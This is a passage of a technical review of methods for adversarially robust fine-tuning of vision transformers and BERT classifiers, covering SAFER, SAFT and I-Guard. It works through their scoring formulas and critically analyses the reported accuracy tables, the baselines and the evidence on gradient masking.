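| ViT-S | 50.86 | 45.93 | 46.12 | 68.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.63 | 54.65 | 55.37 | 56.98 |
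| WRN-34-10 | 57.40 | 55.01 | 57.11 | 59.02 |

On both transformers, RiFT and CLAT performed worse than plain adversarial training. Gopal and colleagues attribute this to "feature-based" scores, but that explanation does not fit RiFT, because Zhu and colleagues defined its score by changes to a layer's weights rather than by the layer's features.

RiFT's reported losses of 3.8 and 4.9 points are also larger than the method allows. Its mixing step can always keep the old weights, and it limits any loss to 0.1 points relative to the starting network. Either Gopal and colleagues left out this step or they started RiFT from a weaker network than the one in the table. The second is plausible because the plain-training figures for both transformers match those of Mo and colleagues to the second decimal place. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the older scores choose the wrong layers.

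### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAFER's score comes from work on ordinary overfitting. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proved that, under some technical conditions and with high probability,

$$L_D(w) \;\le\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_S(w+\epsilon) \;+\; h\!\left(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2\right)$$

Here L_D is the loss on new data, L_S the loss on the training data, *w* the weights, and *h* an increasing function. The maximum is the highest training loss within distance ρ of the current weights. Sharpness is this maximum minus L_S(*w*).

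Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, trains a network to have a low loss throughout this neighbourhood. Each step computes the gradient *g*, moves the weights uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. SAM resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 3.5% to 2.7%, even though Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs.

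### From sharpness to a gradient norm

SAFER applies this definition to one layer at a time and replaces the ordinary loss with the adversarial loss. For layer *i* with weights w_i, and a batch B of images,

$$\gamma_i = \sum_{x \in B}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i+\epsilon,\,x) - L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i,\,x)\right]$$

Solving this maximum for every layer would be slow. For a small change ε, however, the loss is nearly linear:

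$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i+\epsilon,\,x) \approx L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i,\,x) + \epsilon^{\top} g_i(x)$$

where g_i(x) is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights. The first term on the right cancels in the definition of γ_i. The remaining product is largest when ε points along the gradient and has the full length ρ, which gives ρ‖g_i(x)‖. Since ρ is the same for every layer, it does not affect the ranking, and the score becomes

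$$\gamma_i \;\propto\; \sum_{x \in B} \|g_i(x)\|_2$$

Gopal and colleagues compute the scores of all layers in a single backward pass. In most software, this pass combines the gradients of all images in the batch. These gradients can partly cancel, so the computed score may differ from the one the formula gives.

They interpret a high score as a sign that the layer is prone to overfitting. But the approximation keeps only the slope of the loss, which would also be steep for a layer that still has much to learn. The link between sharpness and overfitting is also uncertain in transformers. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured 56 normally trained ViT-B models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found that the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

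### Does the score favour large layers?

If every weight in a layer has a gradient of about the same size, the layer's gradient norm grows with the square root of the number of weights. SAFER chooses from 36 layers in a 12-block transformer, three per block. These are presumably the combined query, key and value matrices, the output projection, and the feed-forward part, with sizes in the ratio 3:1:8. If gradients per weight were equal across layers, a feed-forward layer would score about 2.8 times as high as an output projection.

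Size alone does not determine the ranking, though. On DeiT-Ti, layers 11 and 10 score highest. If layers are numbered in network order, neighbouring layers have different types, so at most one of these two is a feed-forward layer. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) give a clearer example in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*. In several pretrained transformers, the embedding layer, which turns image patches into tokens, had by far the largest gradient norm despite holding less than 1% of the weights. They traced this mainly to the optimizer used in pretraining. Freezing this layer improved accuracy on shifted data in their experiments, which involved no attacks. SAFER, by contrast, trains the layers with the largest gradients.

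The score also depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose we multiply a block's value matrix W_V by ten and divide its output matrix W_O by ten, ignoring biases. The network computes the same function, but the gradient for W_V shrinks tenfold and the gradient for W_O grows tenfold. This could change SAFER's ranking.

Other methods normalize the gradient norm in different ways:

- *GRASS* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, divides by the number of weights. This removes the advantage of large layers but may overcorrect, because the norm tends to grow only with the square root of that number.
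- *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) divides by the norm of the layer's weights. This makes the dependence on scale worse, since multiplying the weights by ten would then cut the score a hundredfold.
- *ASAM* (2021) instead measures weight changes relative to the weights themselves, which makes sharpness independent of such rescaling.

RiFT's score also uses a relative limit. Applying SAFER's linear approximation to it gives the gradient norm multiplied by the weight norm, so the two scores are closely related. RiFT tunes the lowest-scoring layer to protect robustness, while SAFER tunes the highest-scoring ones to increase it. Gopal and colleagues did not test a normalized version of their score, so it is unclear whether normalizing it would lead to a better choice of layers.

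### The training procedure

SAFER has four steps:

1. Train on clean images for fewer than ten epochs, and then train all the weights with PGD adversarial training for about 50 epochs.
2. Compute every layer's score on one batch of attacked images and select about 5% of the layers.
3. Freeze the other layers and apply SAM to the selected ones, using attacked images.
4. Compute the scores again every ten epochs and update the selection.

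Changing the weights in the SAM step also changes which perturbation of the image is worst. To save time, SAFER reuses the adversarial images it generated before changing the weights. SAM then adds one backward pass, which is little computation compared with the attack's 20 steps.

For DeiT-Ti and ViT-S, 5% of the layers is about two of the 36. If each block divides into layers as described above, two layers could hold from 1.4% of the blocks' weights (two projections) to 11% (two feed-forward parts). Tuning more than two layers lowered accuracy on both networks, more steeply on ViT-S, whose layers are larger.

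In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize SAFER for selecting layers greedily, because a layer whose gradient is small for a while may never be selected. Their method draws layers at random, giving layers with larger gradients a higher probability and every layer a minimum probability. They tested it on ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the method would improve adversarial training.

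### Main results

Gopal and colleagues tested ten transformers from four families. DeiT has nearly the same architecture as ViT, ConViT adds a bias towards local patterns, and Swin computes attention within small windows. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column is the difference between SAFER's accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack.

| Network | Plain training, AutoAttack | SAM on all layers, AutoAttack | SAFER, AutoAttack | SAFER, PGD-20 | Gap |
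|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 | 45.12 | 50.12 | 68.50 | 18.38 |
| DeiT-S | 47.10 | 46.55 | 51.58 | 70.26 | 18.68 |
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 48.11 | 50.12 | 68.89 | 18.77 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 51.84 | 53.51 | 71.95 | 18.44 |
| ConViT-Ti | 29.65 | – | 48.19 | 51.72 | 3.53 |
| ConViT-S | 30.60 | 45.02 | 50.00 | 56.55 | 6.55 |
| ConViT-B | 34.21 | – | 51.51 | 56.21 | 4.70 |
| Swin-Ti | 45.98 | – | 49.01 | 50.99 | 1.98 |
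| Swin-S | 44.88 | 47.25 | 50.10 | 52.00 | 1.90 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 | – | 52.00 | 53.65 | 1.65 |

SAFER had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on every network. Clean accuracy rose too, for example from 75.46% to 82.36% on DeiT-Ti. Under AutoAttack, SAFER beat plain training by 17 to 19 points on the ConViT family and by 3.0 to 6.5 points on the other networks. The ConViT gains are larger mostly because plain training barely worked on those networks. Mo and colleagues had already raised ConViT-S to 48.85% by weakening the attack at the start of training, and SAFER beat that result by only 1.15 points.

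The plain-training baselines come from a different recipe than SAFER's. Nearly all of them match the figures of Mo and colleagues, who trained for 40 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and augmentations that blend images together. SAFER used simpler augmentations and a budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of a plainly trained DeiT-Ti falls by about four points for each 1/255 added to the budget, so the smaller budget could explain roughly 1.4 points of SAFER's 6.5-point lead on that model.

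SAM on all layers is a better baseline, because Gopal and colleagues appear to have trained those networks themselves. SAFER gained 5.0 points over it on both DeiT networks, 2.9 on Swin-S, 2.0 on ViT-S and 1.7 on ViT-B. The ConViT-S figure for SAM is doubtful because it is 45.02% under AutoAttack but 38.65% under PGD-20, and AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The published results contain seven such reversals across the three datasets.

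### How much the choice of layers matters

Two control experiments changed how SAFER selects layers. One picked them at random throughout the tuning stage. The other kept the first selection for all 20 epochs of tuning. Each cell gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 and then under AutoAttack:

| Layers tuned | DeiT-Ti | ViT-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, re-ranked | 68.50 / 50.12 | 68.89 / 50.12 | 53.65 / 52.00 |
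| Highest scores, fixed | 64.49 / 47.53 | 63.12 / 46.21 | 50.45 / 50.19 |
| Random | 65.46 / 45.38 | 64.35 / 46.19 | 49.72 / 44.38 |
| All, with SAM | 54.45 / 45.12 | 52.10 / 48.11 | – |

Under AutoAttack, the choice of layers accounts for nearly all of SAFER's advantage on DeiT-Ti. Selecting random layers did only 0.3 points better than applying SAM to the whole network, while selecting the highest-scoring layers did 5.0 points better. On ViT-S and Swin-B, random layers did slightly worse than plain adversarial training. This is good evidence that the score selects layers better than chance, but it does not show that the score works by finding layers that overfit.

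Under PGD-20, by contrast, randomly chosen layers gave 11 of the 14 points that SAFER gained over SAM on DeiT-Ti, so most of that improvement does not depend on the score.

The ranking is stable across datasets. The five highest-scoring layers of DeiT-Ti are the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for ViT-S and Swin-B only one of the five differs. Gopal and colleagues infer that some layers inherently tend to overfit. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, reporting that the architecture also gives certain layers consistently larger gradients in ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the task.

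Re-ranking still helped, adding between 1.8 and 3.9 points under AutoAttack. With 20 epochs of tuning and a new ranking every ten, the selection can have changed only once. Gopal and colleagues suggest that tuning a layer makes it less sharp, so that others then rank above it. In a 150-epoch experiment with DeiT-Ti, robust accuracy kept rising with SAFER but declined when the whole network was trained with SAM.

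### SAFER with LoRA and DoRA

Gopal and colleagues also combined SAFER with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank change to the direction. They report only PGD-20 for these models, again on CIFAR-10:

| Network and update | Plain training | SAM | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, LoRA | 40.23 | 51.45 | 63.50 |
| DeiT-Ti, DoRA | 42.86 | 53.82 | 65.55 |
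| ViT-B, LoRA | 60.70 | 65.10 | 70.20 |
| ViT-B, DoRA | 61.50 | 66.10 | 71.30 |
| ViT-L, LoRA | 48.84 | 67.22 | 68.42 |
| ViT-L, DoRA | 50.23 | 68.34 | 69.92 |

SAFER scored highest in every row, but on ViT-L, the largest model, it improved on SAM by less than two points. The ViT-B figures are puzzling because plain training reached 60.70% with LoRA but only 52.98% when all the weights were trained, whereas Wang and colleagues found LoRA about two points below full training on ViT-B. Without AutoAttack results, we cannot tell how much of the robustness in this table is real.

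### The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack

On DeiT-Ti, SAFER raised robust accuracy over plain training by 20.4 points under PGD-20 (from 48.10% to 68.50%) but by only 6.5 points under AutoAttack (from 43.62% to 50.12%). The AutoAttack gain is more reliable, because a weak attack can fail even on images that are not robustly classified. For about 18% of the test images, PGD-20 failed against the SAFER model even though AutoAttack found an adversarial example within the budget.

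Some gap is normal, but this one is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from 3.3 to 4.6 points in the plainly trained models of Mo and colleagues. In the models of Wang and colleagues, including those with only a few trained weights, it ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 points.

The large gaps occur only on the four ViT and DeiT networks, and only on CIFAR-10. For DeiT-Ti, the gap was 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, it was only 3.4 points when SAFER followed a different initial training method. Selecting layers by sharpness does not seem to cause the large gaps, because tuning random layers also left gaps of 20 points on DeiT-Ti and 18 on ViT-S.

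Gopal and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not responsible, and give two kinds of evidence. One is a transfer test, in which they make adversarial examples against one network and try them on another. These examples should do less damage than a direct attack, since the attacker cannot use the target's gradients. If they do more, the target's gradients were probably a poor guide for the direct attack. They report that the networks were more accurate under transferred attacks than under direct ones, as expected without masking.

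Examples transferred from another model should do less damage than a direct attack, and they do when both attacks are AutoAttack. For DeiT-S, examples transferred from DeiT-Ti left 54.45% accuracy, compared with 51.58% under direct AutoAttack. But direct PGD-20, the attack in doubt, left 70.26%, so the transferred examples fooled DeiT-S far more often than direct PGD-20 did, even though they were made without access to the model. All nine transfers of AutoAttack examples to DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and ViT-S did more damage than direct PGD-20, leaving between 52% and 57% accuracy. On Swin-B, where accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack differs by less than two points, transferred examples did less damage than direct PGD-20.

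The PGD transfer results also include a counterexample. ViT-S kept 68.89% accuracy under direct PGD-20, but less under PGD examples transferred from the other three networks (68.40%, 64.23% and 68.50%). ViT-S therefore shows signs of gradient masking by Gopal and colleagues' own criterion.

As further evidence against gradient masking, Gopal and colleagues report that longer PGD attacks hardly changed the results. On DeiT-Ti, accuracy was 68.12% after 50 steps and 68.04% after 100. This rules out PGD-20 merely stopping too early, but not masking, because extra steps help little if the gradient has vanished or points the wrong way. A breakdown of the AutoAttack results by component attack would help settle the question, but they do not give one.

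Gopal and colleagues ran FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, separately, and SAFER's DeiT-Ti reached only 28.15% accuracy. An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the model also classifies it correctly under FAB, so this figure is compatible with the 50.12% AutoAttack result only if the separate test used a larger budget or different settings. They do not state FAB's budget, so even the AutoAttack figure needs an independent check.

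## Selecting individual weights

Selecting a whole layer trains every weight in it, including any that contribute little to robustness. The gradient has a separate value for each weight, so weights can also be selected individually. SAFT (sparse adversarial fine-tuning; Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses these values to select scattered weights in image classifiers. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) also ranks individual weights in text classifiers, but then trains the whole matrices and vectors that contain the top-ranked ones.

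### How SAFT chooses weights

SAFT starts from a normally trained network and has four steps:

1. For one calibration epoch, attack the training images and compute the gradient of the adversarial loss for every weight.
2. Average the absolute value of each weight's gradient over the epoch.
3. Give the 5% of weights with the highest averages a one in the mask, and all others a zero.
4. Train the network adversarially for 40 epochs without changing the mask.

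The score of weight *i* is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta, x, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The masked update then changes only the selected weights, which Wang and colleagues call robustness-critical parameters.

Suppose a network has four weights and calibration uses two batches of images. The gradients are 0.5 and −0.5 for the first weight, 0.2 and 0.2 for the second, 0.1 and 0.04 for the third, and 0.05 and −0.01 for the fourth. Averaging their absolute values gives scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03. If we keep the top quarter, only the first weight trains. If its value is 0.30, its new gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.04, it moves to 0.28. Without the absolute values, the first weight's gradients would have cancelled and it would have ranked last.

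Fixed masks of this kind predate SAFT. In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) chose weights by their Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to a weight changes the model's predictions. They estimated it by averaging squared gradients on ordinary data. Training 0.5% of the weights of the language model BERT-large matched training all of them on a set of language tasks.

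Squared and absolute gradients can rank weights differently. For example, one weight might have a gradient of 0.3 on every image, and another a gradient of 1 on a fifth of the images and zero on the rest. SAFT's score is higher for the first (0.3 against 0.2), while the squared score is higher for the second (0.2 against 0.09). Both scores describe only the effect of small changes to the starting weights. SAFT's score also depends on the scale of the weights, as SAFER's does.

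### How many weights does SAFT train?

The six matrices in each of ViT-B's 12 blocks hold 84.9 million weights in total, so 5% of them should be about 4.2 million. Wang and colleagues report 3.1 million, or 3.6% of the network.

The most likely reason is that the search left out the query, key and value matrices. Without them, the blocks hold 63.7 million weights, and 5% of that is 3.2 million. This explanation fits the ViT-S figure even better. ViT-S tokens are 384 numbers wide, as *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) lists, so 5% would be 1.06 million weights with all six matrices and 0.80 million without those three, and the reported figure is 0.8 million. The omission could easily be accidental, because code for vision transformers often stores the three matrices as one layer, as in the ViT-B model that *Cluster Paths* (2025) describes. A search for three separate matrices would miss them.

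Swin-B does not fit this explanation. SAFT trained 4.1 million of its 85.9 million weights, or 4.8%, which is too many if the search had skipped a quarter of them. The cause is therefore uncertain. If the search did skip those weights in ViT-B and ViT-S, SAFT never adjusted how their tokens attend to each other, and its "5%" means 5% of only three quarters of the weights in their blocks.

### Is robustness concentrated in a few weights?

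Wang and colleagues argue that a small set of weights accounts for most of a network's robustness. Their evidence comes from gradient sizes, an experiment that sets weights to zero, and training runs that update only the selected weights, and each kind supports a different claim.

On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total score. The average gradient was therefore about 40 times as large for selected weights as for unselected ones. The share was 61.9% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it was 43.2%.

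Wang and colleagues compare these shares with 5%, the share expected if all gradients were equally large. A fairer comparison would allow for some natural variation. If the scores were spread like the absolute values of normally distributed numbers, the top 5% would account for about 15% of the total. The measured shares are still far higher, so the gradients are strongly concentrated. But a large gradient shows only that a small change to the weight would quickly alter the adversarial loss, not that the trained network will depend on that weight.

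Setting weights to zero tests how much a trained network relies on them. In the fully trained ViT-B, zeroing the robustness-critical parameters cut accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the network trained with SAFT. The last column below divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy to give the share of the damaged network's correct classifications that remain correct under attack.

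| Weights set to zero (5%) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | Robust share of correct images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.55 | 44.41 | 54 |
| Random | 76.41 | 39.86 | 52 |
| Largest | 62.69 | 18.75 | 30 |
| Robustness-critical | 30.60 | 6.23 | 20 |

Zeroing the robustness-critical parameters also removes most of the clean accuracy, so these weights are not specific to robustness. An image that the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust, and such images account for about half of the drop in robust accuracy on a proportional scale. The other half comes from lost robustness among the images that the network still classifies correctly without an attack.

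Zeroing a weight removes both the value learned in normal training and the change made by adversarial training. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, one could take the fully trained network and reset the selected weights to their values before adversarial training. If robustness also collapsed in this test, the changes to those weights would be essential.

Even that would not show which weights are best to train. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing which layers of GPT-J, a language model, held a fact barely helped predict how well editing a given layer would change it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the fact's measured location raised this only to 94.8%. The experiments involved facts rather than robustness, but they show why a zeroing test cannot replace a training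 test.

Training only the selected weights was sufficient on ViT-B, where SAFT reached 44.41% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 43.60% for full adversarial training. This result does not show whether other sets of weights would do equally well.

### SAFT compared with full adversarial training

The table gives accuracies in percent, with full training before each arrow and SAFT after it. The last two rows use the TRADES and MART losses in place of standard adversarial training. MART puts extra weight on images that the network already misclassifies.

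| Network, dataset and loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 → 82.55 | 43.60 → 44.41 | 41.16 → 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 → 78.13 | 42.60 → 41.49 | 40.53 → 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 → 67.37 | 39.03 → 37.05 | 35.92 → 33.20 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | – | 48.95 → 49.32 | – |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 → 62.60 | 24.42 → 24.84 | 22.58 → 21.80 |
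| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 → 54.40 | 18.64 → 18.01 | 14.92 → 14.34 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.24 → 87.00 | 42.88 → 43.07 | 41.38 → 41.04 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.91 → 70.68 | 48.73 → 45.12 | 44.73 → 40.50 |

SAFT comes close to full training in most rows, which is impressive for a method that updates less than 5% of the weights, but it rarely does better. Under AutoAttack, it beats full training only on ViT-B with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by 0.45 points, or 45 of the 10,000 test images. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 5.2 points lower in every comparison except TRADES.

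SAFT loses the most robustness with MART, where it scores 4.2 points lower than full training under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues suggest that MART's reweighting of individual images benefits from updating every weight. Full training with MART also gives the most robust ViT-B in their CIFAR-10 experiments, three points ahead of the best SAFT model under AutoAttack, but with lower clean accuracy.

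Wang and colleagues argue that SAFT can beat full training because updating few weights reduces robust overfitting. Tests on shifted data give this some support. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, SAFT's accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.20%, against 25.05% for full training. This lead was much larger than on the original test set. SAFT also led on images from another collection and on three sets of corrupted images. LoRA was less robust than full training on the original test set but more robust on CIFAR-10.1, with 27.10%. The advantage on new data may therefore come simply from restricting the update, not from SAFT's choice of weights.

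However, the full-training baseline for SAFT is weak, with 41.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three other groups got much higher accuracy when they adversarially trained all of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Mo and colleagues reached 49.06%, *FullLoRA* (2024) reports 48.26%, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports 47.6%. Mo and colleagues trained on blended images, but that explains little of the difference, because they still reached 48.33% with only simple cropping and flipping.

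The learning rate may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 0.04, while Mo and colleagues and *FullLoRA* both used 0.1 for full training. The shortfall of six to eight points is much larger than SAFT's lead of 0.45 points, so the comparison shows only that SAFT nearly matches full training under one recipe, not that training fewer weights can beat full training at its best. SAFT might also improve with a better recipe.

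### Does the choice of weights matter?

To test the score, Wang and colleagues also trained ViT-B with three other masks of the same size: a random mask, one containing the weights with the largest values, and one containing the weights with the largest gradients on clean images. All four runs used the same training schedule and random seed.

| How the 5% was chosen | Overlap with SAFT's choice (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
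|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 5 | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest weights | 5.27 | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest clean gradients | 30.94 | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest adversarial gradients (SAFT) | 100 | 82.55 | 44.41 |

Selecting weights at random here loses more than 32 points of robust accuracy and 30 points of clean accuracy, whereas selecting layers at random in SAFER lost only a few points.

Much of the difference could come from the shared learning rate, though. A small step of plain gradient descent reduces the loss by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the trained weights. If the top 5% of weights account for 67.7% of the absolute gradient, they account for at least 67.7% of the squared gradient, because squaring favours large values. A random 5% accounts for about 5% on average. At the same learning rate, the loss would therefore initially fall at least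 13 times more slowly with a random mask.

Random masks can work well with a higher learning rate. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method. In ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, training a random 1% of the weights reached 98.5% accuracy, the same as training all of them, but the best learning rate was 100 times higher. With a random 0.1%, accuracy was 98.3% and the best rate was 1,000 times higher. They found that sparser random masks need larger steps because good solutions are further away, and that these steps remain stable because the loss is flatter.

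Partial methods need higher learning rates in adversarial training too. In *FullLoRA*, the learning rate was 0.1 for full training but between 0.5 and 5 for most of the partial methods. Training randomly selected weights can therefore probably work better than it did in the control experiment of Wang and colleagues. Adversarial training is harder than ordinary fine-tuning, so random masks may well remain worse than SAFT even with a tuned learning rate, but the size of SAFT's advantage is unknown.

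Another problem with the clean-gradient control is that its scores may depend mostly on a few difficult images. The starting network already classified nearly all clean test images correctly, and confident correct answers produce small gradients. Under attack, it got every test image wrong, so nearly every image contributed to the adversarial scores.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this control that SAFT's gain comes from weights that only the adversarial score selects. The overlap between the two masks, about 1.5% of the searched weights, gives some support for this. SAFT reached 43.71% under PGD-20 with a mask of only 1%, and if most of that 1% were among the shared weights, the clean mask should have done much better than 25.36%. A direct test would train the shared weights and the remaining ones separately, with a tuned learning rate for each.

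### Mask size, attacks and drift

Wang and colleagues also varied how many weights SAFT trains on ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Weights selected | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51 | 43.71 | 40.82 |
| 3% | 81.56 | 43.88 | 41.20 |
| 5% | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |
| 7% | 82.66 | 44.71 | 41.68 |
| All (full training) | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |

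Training seven times as many weights adds only about one point to each measure. For robustness, a mask of 1% is nearly as good as one of 5%. With 7% of the weights trained, clean accuracy is still 2.4 points below full training, so closing the gap probably takes many more weights. Robust accuracy is still rising slightly at 7% but is lower when all the weights are trained, so the best share is above 5% and possibly far above 7%.

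The attack used for calibration has little effect on which weights are selected. Masks from PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW-20 (a PGD variant with a different loss) shared between 82.8% and 92.4% of their weights, where random masks would share about 5%. A user can therefore calibrate with an attack that needs little compute. Wang and colleagues infer that the selected weights reflect the structure of the model.

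The selection depends much more on when one computes the scores. A mask recomputed after one epoch of SAFT shared 95.65% of its weights with the original. By epoch 10 the overlap had fallen to 55.73%, and it then stayed about the same, ending at 57.58%. SAFT had therefore frozen, from the start, more than 40% of the weights that had the largest gradients at the end of training. The overlap also fell to about half when Wang and colleagues trained the whole network, so freezing did not cause the drift.

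The robustness-critical parameters are thus specific to the network at the start of adversarial training, and measuring them later would identify many different weights. A fixed mask still works, perhaps because a small core of weights is enough. Choosing new weights during training might work better, as re-selecting layers did in CLAT and SAFER, but Wang and colleagues have not tested this.

### I-Guard: from single weights to whole modules

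Attacks on text usually change the spelling because they cannot make tiny changes to continuous values. Mamta and Cocarascu studied phonetic misspellings, such as "neveeeeer" for "never", and "leet" spellings, which replace letters with similar-looking digits. They trained BERT, a language model, to check claims about climate change, and changes like these cut its accuracy from 71.61% to about 50%.

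I-Guard looks for the weights responsible for such errors. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin and Borgnia (2021) had earlier done something similar for image classifiers. Switching off the weights they identified as responsible for an error improved the prediction. Tuning a few of those weights on one misclassified image also corrected errors on similar images.

The procedure in I-Guard starts from a trained classifier:

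1. Alter the training texts, and collect 200 pairs in which the model classifies the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.
2. For each text, set a random quarter of the weights to zero, compute the gradient of the loss, and multiply each weight by its gradient. Do this ten times and add up the absolute values.
3. Subtract each weight's total on the original texts from its total on the altered texts.
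4. Take the weights with the largest differences, usually between 50 and 300 of them, and unfreeze every module that contains one.
5. Train those modules on a mixture of original and altered texts.

Written as a formula, the score of weight *i* is

$$I_i = \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{adv}}}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left|w_i^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| \;-\; \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{orig}}}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left|w_i^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

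where D_adv and D_orig are the altered and original texts, and w⁽ᵏ⁾ are the weights after the *k*-th random removal.

I-Guard uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a group's result among its members by averaging how much each member adds to every possible subgroup. With 110 million weights as members, an exact calculation is infeasible. I-Guard therefore samples a few subsets and multiplies each weight by its gradient to approximate how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero.

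I-Guard's score differs a lot from SAFT's because it includes the weight's own size. A weight close to zero scores low however large its gradient is, although training might change it a great deal. But using the product of weight and gradient solves the scaling problem, because multiplying a matrix by ten makes its gradients ten times smaller. The subtraction may have little effect, since the loss is usually small on correctly classified texts and large on misclassified ones.

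Mamta and Cocarascu tested I-Guard on climate claims, on social media posts that mix Hindi and English, and on a larger set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Each cell gives accuracy on original texts and then on altered texts, in percent:

| Task and attack | No defence | Full adversarial training | I-Guard | Share tuned by I-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, phonetic | 71.61 / 51.21 | 71.44 / 75.17 | 69.27 / 69.79 | 21.8% |
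| Claims, leet | 71.61 / 49.91 | 71.61 / 76.90 | 72.13 / 74.82 | 26.1% |
| Posts, phonetic | 67.26 / 40.46 | 67.13 / 60.43 | 67.96 / 56.31 | 29.0% |
| Posts, leet | 67.26 / 40.25 | 65.72 / 72.16 | 67.78 / 67.13 | 27.7% |
| Tweets, phonetic | 90.31 / 71.62 | 89.45 / 90.77 | 90.20 / 90.82 | 7.2% |

I-Guard recovers most of the accuracy lost to misspellings. On altered texts, it scores 2 to 5 points below full training in four of the five tests and matches it on the tweets. On original texts, it beats full training by 0.5 to 2.1 points in four of the tests. It also helps with simpler changes that the model did not train on. On climate claims with deleted, inserted or repeated characters, I-Guard raised accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 69%.

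Some models in the table are more accurate on altered texts than on the originals. This should not happen if the attacker targets the defended model, because a text that the model already gets wrong needs no alteration. The attack therefore probably targeted the original model. An attacker who chose new misspellings for the defended model might do more damage, so this is a weaker test than the attacks on SAFT.

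The share of weights that I-Guard trains can jump abruptly. For phonetic attacks on climate claims, the 50 top-ranked weights lie in modules that contain 0.016% of BERT's weights, or about 17,500. The smallest matrix in BERT's attention layers has nearly 590,000 weights, so these modules must be small vectors, such as biases and normalization values. Training these modules gave 67.88% accuracy on original texts and 68.48% on altered ones.

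Going from the top 100 weights to the top 150 increased the share of weights trained from 0.020% to 21.79%. This increase almost exactly matches the size of BERT's two largest lookup tables, which hold a vector for each of 30,522 word pieces and 512 positions. Apparently, a few high-ranking weights in these tables were enough to unfreeze all 23.8 million of their weights. The larger selection improved accuracy by only about one point on both original and altered texts. For leet attacks, a similar jump also unfroze what appear to be two feed-forward matrices, and accuracy on altered texts rose by six points, from 68.83% to 74.82%.

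Mamta and Cocarascu also compared I-Guard with training a random 30% of the weights, on leet spellings in the Hindi and English posts. Accuracy on original texts was almost the same (67.78% for I-Guard, 67.55% for random weights), but I-Guard was more accurate on altered texts (67.13% against 62.98%). This lead is modest evidence for the score, because it amounts to about 32 of the 776 test posts. When both methods trained only on altered texts, random weights were three points more accurate than I-Guard on altered texts but 15 points less accurate on original ones.

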